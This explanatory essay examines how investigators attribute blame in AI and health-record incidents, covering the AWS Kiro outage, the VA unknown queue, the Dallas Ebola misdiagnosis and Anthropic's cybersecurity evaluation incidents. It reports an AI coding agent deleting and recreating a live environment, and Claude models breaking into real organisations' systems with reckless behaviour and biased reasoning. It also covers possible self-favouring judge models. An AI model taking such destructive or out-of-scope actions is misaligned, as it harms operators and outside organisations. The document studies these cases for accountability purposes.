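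Guo and colleagues also tried searching the whole path upstream and choosing the lowest-scoring step. Accuracy rose from 72% to 75%, but false attributions rose from 6% to 14%, because the search could pick a distant mistake that a later step had already corrected. Engineers found that investigating the false attributions took more time than the extra correct ones saved, so the shorter search remained the default. Hospital teams make a similar choice when they decide how many times to ask "why?", but they rarely know how often the deeper answer is wrong. After a serious injury, an investigator might reasonably accept more false attributions than an engineer fixing routine bugs.

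The method was most useful when a fault in the product looked like a model error. During a four-month pilot, it traced 23% of one customer-service agent's failures to a bug that cut off text while the system was retrieving company policies. Fixing the bug lowered the agent's failure rate by eight percentage points. The engineers also reported that the median time to find a cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes, but the first figure came from their recollections and the second from system logs.

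### Ranking rival explanations

An investigator may get more use from a short list of explanations than from a single answer. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, built a system that produces one for failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. It starts from a brief ticket and a recording of the drive, which it condenses into a timeline. Up to five AI analysts then work separately:

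- one builds a timeline and a tree of possible faults
- one looks for alternative explanations, partly by asking "why?" repeatedly
- one traces the behaviour through the code
- one looks for a recent code change that could have introduced the fault, and abstains if it finds no evidence of one
- one tests the theory of the person who filed the ticket, if there is one

Only the last analyst sees that theory, so a wrong guess can't bias the others. Each analyst must include evidence against every hypothesis it proposes, or report that it found none. Hypotheses that several analysts reach independently rank higher.

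On 12 past incidents, the researchers compared the system with a single agent that had the same model and tools. In ten incidents, the system's top three hypotheses included the file that engineers eventually fixed, compared with eight for the single agent. With so few incidents, the difference could easily be due to chance. The system cost a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. The analyst looking for recent changes abstained in 11 of the 12 cases, which is better than making up a cause, but its one hypothesis was wrong.

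Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers who knew the fix judged whether any of the system's top three hypotheses identified the defect. One accepted a hypothesis in nine cases and the other in four. In three cases the system pointed to the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted its explanation.

The reporter's theory can mislead or help the diagnosis, as two incidents show. In one, a truck had stopped at the edge of a forbidden drop-off, and the reporter blamed its speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory and missed the defect. An analyst who hadn't seen the theory worked out that a brief burst of speed had switched off the search for dangerous ground. Because no other analyst found this, the system ranked it third. In the other incident, only the analyst testing the reporter's theory reached an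 explanation that both engineers rated fully correct.

The analysts all ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and could share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. A study by In and colleagues found that different models disagreed with one another more than repeated runs of the same model did, and that models from different families, when combined, matched the experts better. Agreement might be more informative if the analysts ran on different models.

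### What the logs leave out

All these tools depend on the available records. With a good log of the methotrexate case, they could help distinguish a model error from a failed dose check or a bad instruction. They would rarely show that the clinic had overbooked its clinicians, how it had trained them, or what the clinician thought a signature confirmed.

Even an error inside the log can be impossible to detect without outside knowledge. If the old record is wrong and every later step uses it correctly, every step may look fine. AgentEval differed from most human raters on 156 step scores, and in 31% of these the difference arose because people used knowledge that wasn't in the log. The truck system has a related weakness. It searches for anomalies, so it can miss a message that never arrived.

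Benchmarks give developers little reason to work on human and organisational causes of failure. Wang and colleagues had Claude trace the origin of 95 failures, using a scheme with a category for human and organisational control. None of the failures fell into that category. This is almost no evidence of how often organisations contribute to real incidents, because the runs were automated attempts at set tasks, without overworked staff or confused customers.

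A tool that must name a failing step will pick one from the log, even if the best fix is to hire a pharmacist. The clinic could then wrongly conclude that its workflow was sound. It would be safer to let the tool abstain, as one of the truck analysts can, and to collect the staff rota and interview the clinician regardless of its output.

### Whether a model favours its own maker

A developer's model might also judge the developer's own products too leniently, though there is little evidence so far. In the truck study, Claude Sonnet 5 judged hypotheses it had written itself and accepted at least one hypothesis in nine of the 12 cases, compared with five for GPT-5.6 Terra. One of the human engineers accepted hypotheses in exactly the same nine cases as Claude. The engineers disagreed with each other so much that the study can't show whether Claude was biased towards its own hypotheses or just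 lenient.

Guo and colleagues compared judges more directly. On a customer-service agent that used Claude, GPT-4o caught 92% of the failing steps and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 90%. A judge that favoured its own model family would catch fewer of that family's failures, so this result doesn't quite rule out such favouritism, although they conclude that it does. Any favouritism was probably slight, because the gap was only one percentage point smaller on an agent that used Llama, where GPT-4o caught 86% and Claude caught 85%.

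Neither study tested whether a judge model tends to attribute failures of its own developer's models to a vendor's instructions or a user's mistake, the bias that would matter in a dispute. An investigator can guard against this by giving the same log to judges from different developers. If they disagree, that is a good reason to replay the disputed step, though disagreement alone doesn't prove bias. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that judge models can disagree about detailed attributions even with identical inputs.

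## When the parties dispute the cause

Once an incident becomes a public dispute, outsiders usually have to rely on statements from people who stand to gain or lose from the finding, because they have no log to replay or give to a judge model. In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed while an engineer was using Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and sells. Two months later, the Financial Times and Amazon gave accounts that seemed to contradict each other, although most of their facts are compatible.

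### The Kiro outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let the Kiro agent make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting the service for 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. AWS would normally have required a second person to approve such changes, but these engineers did not need that approval.

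Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) had allowed the disruption, which could also have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, had failed, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting.

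The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was about which part of the company had the outage.

| Point | The Financial Times's report | Amazon | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
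| An engineer was using Kiro when the service failed | Yes | Yes, but AI's involvement was a coincidence | Agreed |
| The access was too broad | Kiro had the operator's permissions | The engineer had more access than expected | Largely agreed; the role's history would show who set it |
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | Yes | Not addressed in its statement | The session log |
| Somebody approved the deletion | Engineers let the agent work without intervention | Kiro asks by default | The record of confirmations |

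Amazon's explanation passes the but-for test if a narrower role would have blocked the deletion, which seems likely. But Kiro's decision may have been necessary too, because the excess permissions might have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen a smaller change. So the misconfigured role doesn't establish that the cause was "not AI."

Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the outage leaves out how likely each tool was to cause it. An engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand, but might have been far less likely to. AWS could test this by giving Kiro and several engineers the same task and permissions in a copy of the system. If Kiro deleted the environment in ten of 100 attempts and the engineers never did, Amazon's argument would be true but misleading. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.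 Outsiders can't check this from its statement, which doesn't give the error rates for AI-assisted and manual changes.

The "user" could be the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever configured the role, perhaps months earlier. If AWS routinely gave agents their operators' permissions, the fault lay in that policy rather than in an individual mistake. If Kiro asks for authorisation by default, somebody either switched that off or approved the deletion. The wording of any request would also matter, because an engineer who approved a request to "apply changes" had less chance to prevent the outage than one who approved a request to delete a live system.

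The case against Kiro also has gaps. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how much each one saw. Even if Kiro chose to delete the environment, an investigator would need its complete input to conclude that the model performed badly. Deletion might have been reasonable if the engineer had asked for a clean rebuild, or if the input had labelled the environment as a test system. A headline that blames the AI tool also omits the permissions and the missing approval, both of which the newspaper reported. On the public evidence, the broad access almost certainly contributed, and Kiro's decision probably did too.

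### What the new peer review implies

After the outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which customers rely on, and trained its staff. The Decoder wrote that the timing "sits uneasily" with the claim that the outage was simply user error. The new rule suggests that Amazon thought a second person could catch similar mistakes. It also fits the report that nobody else had to approve the change in December.

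Adding a second check after an outage doesn't show that the AI was at fault, because a company might add one after a mistake by a person, a tool or both. It also doesn't show that working without the check was careless, since the risk may have become clear only after the outage. US federal courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence or of a defective product, partly because firms might otherwise hesitate to make repairs.

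The rule's scope would be better evidence. Amazon described the reviews as covering production access in general, which fits its account that the problem was permissions. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that mocked Amazon's response, describes them as covering "AI-generated production changes". A rule limited to such changes would suggest that AWS saw a particular risk in the tool. The text of the policy would show which description is right.

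### The retail outages

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and somebody removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. The removal could have been concealment or the correction of a claim that didn't hold up. An investigator would want both drafts and the author's reasons for the change.

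Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a wider impact than it should have. Yet Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI".

That is hard to defend on Amazon's own facts. The outdated wiki page, the tool's advice, the engineer's decision and the weak limits on damage all seem to have contributed. The tool would matter less if the engineer would have read the same page and made the same mistake without it, but Amazon didn't say so. Its statement is more useful for identifying contributing causes than for singling one out, because it suggests at least three possible repairs: updating the wiki, making the tool show the age of its sources, and limiting how far one team's error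 can spread.

### Dallas: a flaw that disappeared overnight

Hospitals had disputes like these long before AI agents. On 25 September 2014, Thomas Duncan went to an emergency department in Dallas with a slight fever, a sharp headache and abdominal pain. The hospital sent him home. Four days later it diagnosed him with Ebola, the first case diagnosed in the United States, and he died in October.

Texas Health Dallas gave its first explanation in a statement dated 2 October 2014, *Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital Dallas Report on Events Related to Ebola Diagnosis*. Duncan had told a nurse that he had been in Africa, and the nurse entered this in the nursing part of the electronic record. According to the text reproduced by Healthcare Innovation, the doctor and nurses had followed protocol, but the hospital had found "a flaw" in how the nursing and physician parts of the record interacted.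 The travel question was meant to help nurses give flu vaccines, and the answer "would not automatically appear in the physician's standard workflow". The hospital had already moved the travel history to a place that both doctors and nurses used.

The next day the hospital reversed itself. Health Data Management's *Ebola Misdiagnosis by Texas Hospital Leads to EHR Changes* quotes the correction, which said that the travel history had been available to the whole care team, including in the physicians' workflow, and that "there was no flaw in the EHR". Spokespeople declined to explain what had changed.

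The software's vendor, Epic, welcomed the reversal. McCann's *Missed Ebola diagnosis leads to debate* reports that Epic contacted a trade publication to point out the correction. Epic's president also defended the system in Health Data Management's *Epic Defends Integrity of EHR System at Texas Hospital*. Epic had an interest in the correction, but that isn't evidence that it asked for one.

The two statements may conflict less than they seem to. Information can be available to doctors without appearing automatically, for instance if they have to open another tab. If Dallas worked this way, the hospital changed its judgement of the design more than its account of the facts. The record system would have worked as specified, yet a doctor could still have missed that a feverish patient had just come from Africa. A copy of the doctor's screen and a log of what the doctor opened would have been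 the useful evidence.

The hospital had now cleared its staff in one statement and its software in the other. If both were true, only the patient's vague symptoms could explain the missed diagnosis. In 2015 an independent panel found poor communication in the emergency department and too much reliance on the electronic record to convey critical information, according to Health Data Management's *EHR Challenges at Texas Hospital Led to 2014 Ebola Misdiagnosis* (2015). Given those findings, showing doctors the travel history was a sensible but incomplete fix, because the nurse also needed a reason to tell the doctor in person.

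### Veterans Affairs: orders in an unknown queue

The VA had a longer dispute, and its inspector general could check the system directly. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) concerns record software from Cerner, later bought by Oracle, that a VA medical centre began using in October 2020. Clinicians chose each order's destination from a drop-down menu, which included some destinations the software did not recognise for that order. When a clinician chose one of these, the software sent the order to a holding area called the "unknown queue" without warning, and the order looked complete to the clinician. More than 11,000 orders had gone there by June 2021.

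Clinical reviewers from the VA's own health service linked the queue to 149 adverse events, rating two major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a clinician ordered follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. Nobody scheduled it, and the patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand. The reviewers defined "minor" events as those involving no injury and no extra care, so the total of 149 overstates the harm. But the other 54 events are hard to reconcile with a senior VA official's testimony to Congress in April 2022, which denied any evidence that the system had harmed patients.

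The VA's Deputy Secretary wrote in reply to a draft that "the primary reason an order may go unfulfilled is human error". A clinician had picked the unmatched destination, but the menu offered that choice, the software accepted the signature, and staff could not directly list the orders in the queue until March 2022. The inspector general concluded that the evidence did not support the Deputy Secretary's claim.

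The best evidence came from the VA's older record system, which displayed an alert and refused the signature when a clinician entered an invalid order. Comparing the two systems provides a rough substitution test, because the same kind of mistake was harmless in the older system and could lose an order in the other. Human error may explain how an order became invalid, but not why nobody knew that it was.

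Other disagreements were about definitions. About 77% of the orders in the queue were for radiology, and the Deputy Secretary argued that they should not be counted because they had not gone unfilled. The inspector general kept them because radiology staff had to deal with each one. Both positions are defensible, since the larger number better measures the extra work but the smaller one may be closer to the number of patients who missed care.

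They also disagreed about the vendor. The inspector general found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about the queue before launch, but the Deputy Secretary wrote that Cerner and the VA had developed the queue's purpose and use together. If the Deputy Secretary was right, more of the failure lay in the VA's preparations, because the VA didn't tell its clinicians about the queue until almost a year after launch. It's odd that the Deputy Secretary emphasized the clinicians' mistakes so heavily in the reply while also claiming that the VA had known about the queue all along.

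At a meeting in June 2022, the official in charge of the rollout told the inspectors the repairs were complete and the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had found 522 that morning. They had also found 206 in May, which made it less likely that the June count was a one-day exception. Few investigators of AI incidents have been able to check a company's claim so quickly.

### Anthropic changes its attribution

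During cybersecurity tests built by an outside company, Irregular, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test.

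In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It still called the configuration error the "proximate cause", but now found that the models' reckless behaviour and biased reasoning had also contributed. It admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In the most serious incident, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acted much as before, abandoning its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was real. If the model had simply been misled, the clearer signs should have made more difference.

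The two causes are compatible. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in an isolated test environment, and a more cautious model could also have prevented the harm. Anthropic's prompts contributed too, because they did not define which systems the models could attack. Amazon's account of Kiro resembles Anthropic's July account, which attributed most of what happened to faulty access. Anthropic changed its mind after examining the model's behaviour separately, and Amazon has not published anything that shows whether it examined Kiro's behaviour in the same way.

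Anthropic's revised finding is more credible because it counts against the company's own product, but outsiders can check only part of it. Anthropic published the transcript of the most serious incident, so anyone can compare the model's actions with the company's description. The public can't check the other transcripts, the training data or the search of about 481 million transcripts that found no further cases as severe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate with much wider access. It could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

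In July Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and in September it said the configuration error was in "a third-party evaluation environment". These descriptions could lead to different repairs, such as a clearer agreement about network access or better checks by Irregular. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and an outside investigator should compare its account with Anthropic's.

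### Why the nearest person gets the blame

Contracts can affect how hard each party looks for a cause. *Development of a Taxonomy for Medication-Related Patient Safety Events* lists contracts that shift liability away from software vendors as a known problem with electronic health records. Such a contract reduces what the vendor loses when its screen misleads someone and what the hospital gains by proving it.

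Some vendors' contracts also limited customers' right to share screenshots, which are often the clearest evidence of an interface fault. In 2020 a US federal rule barred makers of certified health record software from imposing most such restrictions, though they could still set some conditions on screenshots. The rule did not cover AI products in general. A clinic that may want to show other clinics how its assistant displayed a methotrexate draft should therefore check its contract in advance.

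Employers also face risks when they assign blame. If the methotrexate clinic reports that it overloaded its clinicians, it gives the patient's lawyer evidence to use against the clinic. If it blames the vendor, it may damage a relationship it depends on. Blaming the clinician who signed will often seem less risky than either.

Amazon was both vendor and employer in the Kiro case. It sells the agent to its cloud customers, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of staff to use the tool every week. A finding against Kiro could hurt sales, and a finding against AWS's policies could raise questions about that target. A misconfigured role is a less damaging explanation for Amazon than either, which is a reason to ask for the logs but not evidence that the explanation is false. The anonymous employees may have had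 motives too. Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October, according to Roytburg, and some staff may have been glad to see its AI tools criticised.

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) develops the idea using cases such as the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

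The clinician in the methotrexate case, who had to sign drafts without enough time or information to check them, fits the description well. The VA's clinicians fit it even better, because they could not have known that their orders had failed to reach their destination.

The idea describes a pattern, though, so an investigator can't assume from it that the operator was blameless. People do ignore clear warnings, share passwords and use products for purposes they know are unsafe. Deployers switch off safeguards to save time. If an AWS engineer had let Kiro run unattended on a live system against a clear rule, a report that blamed only the AI would omit that fact. AWS might then improve the agent and never learn why the engineer broke the rule. Blaming the AI can also protect an organisation by drawing attention away from the managers who decided what the AI could access.

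A fairer approach is to ask what each party knew, what it could have done, and how much time it had. The methotrexate clinician could have opened the chart but had little time and no warning. The vendor had months to add a frequency check. An investigator could list both as contributors and still conclude that the vendor had the better opportunity to prevent the harm.

### Ways to settle a dispute

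When one party holds most of the evidence, the others can do little more than accept or distrust its account. For instance, manufacturers submit most reports about AI medical devices. In the Swedish study of health IT, almost half of the labels changed after manufacturers investigated.

An independent investigator helps most when it can collect its own evidence. VA OIG could open the queue and count the orders, so it did not have to choose between the officials' figure and hospital staff's complaints. But it could not force a repair. The Deputy Secretary accepted both of its recommendations but sent plans that the inspectors judged did not meet their intent. Independent investigations can also be slow. The Dallas panel reported in the year after the misdiagnosis, and in that time an AI developer might delete its logs and retire the model.

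Independence also depends on who controls publication. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which disclosed this and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Neither review was an incident investigation, but the November terms would suit one, because readers who know that a company removed the evidence for a finding can at least discount that finding.

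Shared access to logs is cheaper than a full outside investigation and would resolve many factual disputes. Kiro's session log, the record of any confirmations and the history of the role's permissions would settle most of the points in the table above. Amazon has good reasons to keep some of this private, since details of its permissions could help attackers, but it could let an outside reviewer read the material in confidence. Customers should negotiate this access before anything goes wrong, because a vendor has less reason to agree once it is under suspicion.

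Even with full logs, Epic and the Dallas hospital could have disagreed about whether a doctor should have had to look for the travel history.

The parties could publish joint findings on the facts. In Dallas, the hospital and Epic could have jointly stated what appeared on the doctor's screen and whether the doctor opened the nursing notes. This would have been more informative than two opposite statements about a "flaw". But each party might negotiate to leave out whatever embarrasses it, which would produce the "cause of mutual convenience" that Peerally and colleagues warn about. The patient and the individual clinician may also have no say. Joint findings are safest when they cover only facts that the records support and when someone outside the negotiation can see those records.

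The parties don't have to agree on the cause if the report records their dissent. VA OIG printed the Deputy Secretary's reply as an appendix and answered its main objections, so readers can judge the argument about human error. Similarly, under international rules for aircraft accidents, when investigators reject another participating country's comments on a draft report, that country can have them attached to the final version. Dissent is most useful when it is specific. The Deputy Secretary's general complaint of "material errors or omissions" gave readers little to check, but the objection to counting radiology orders pointed to a real choice about definitions.
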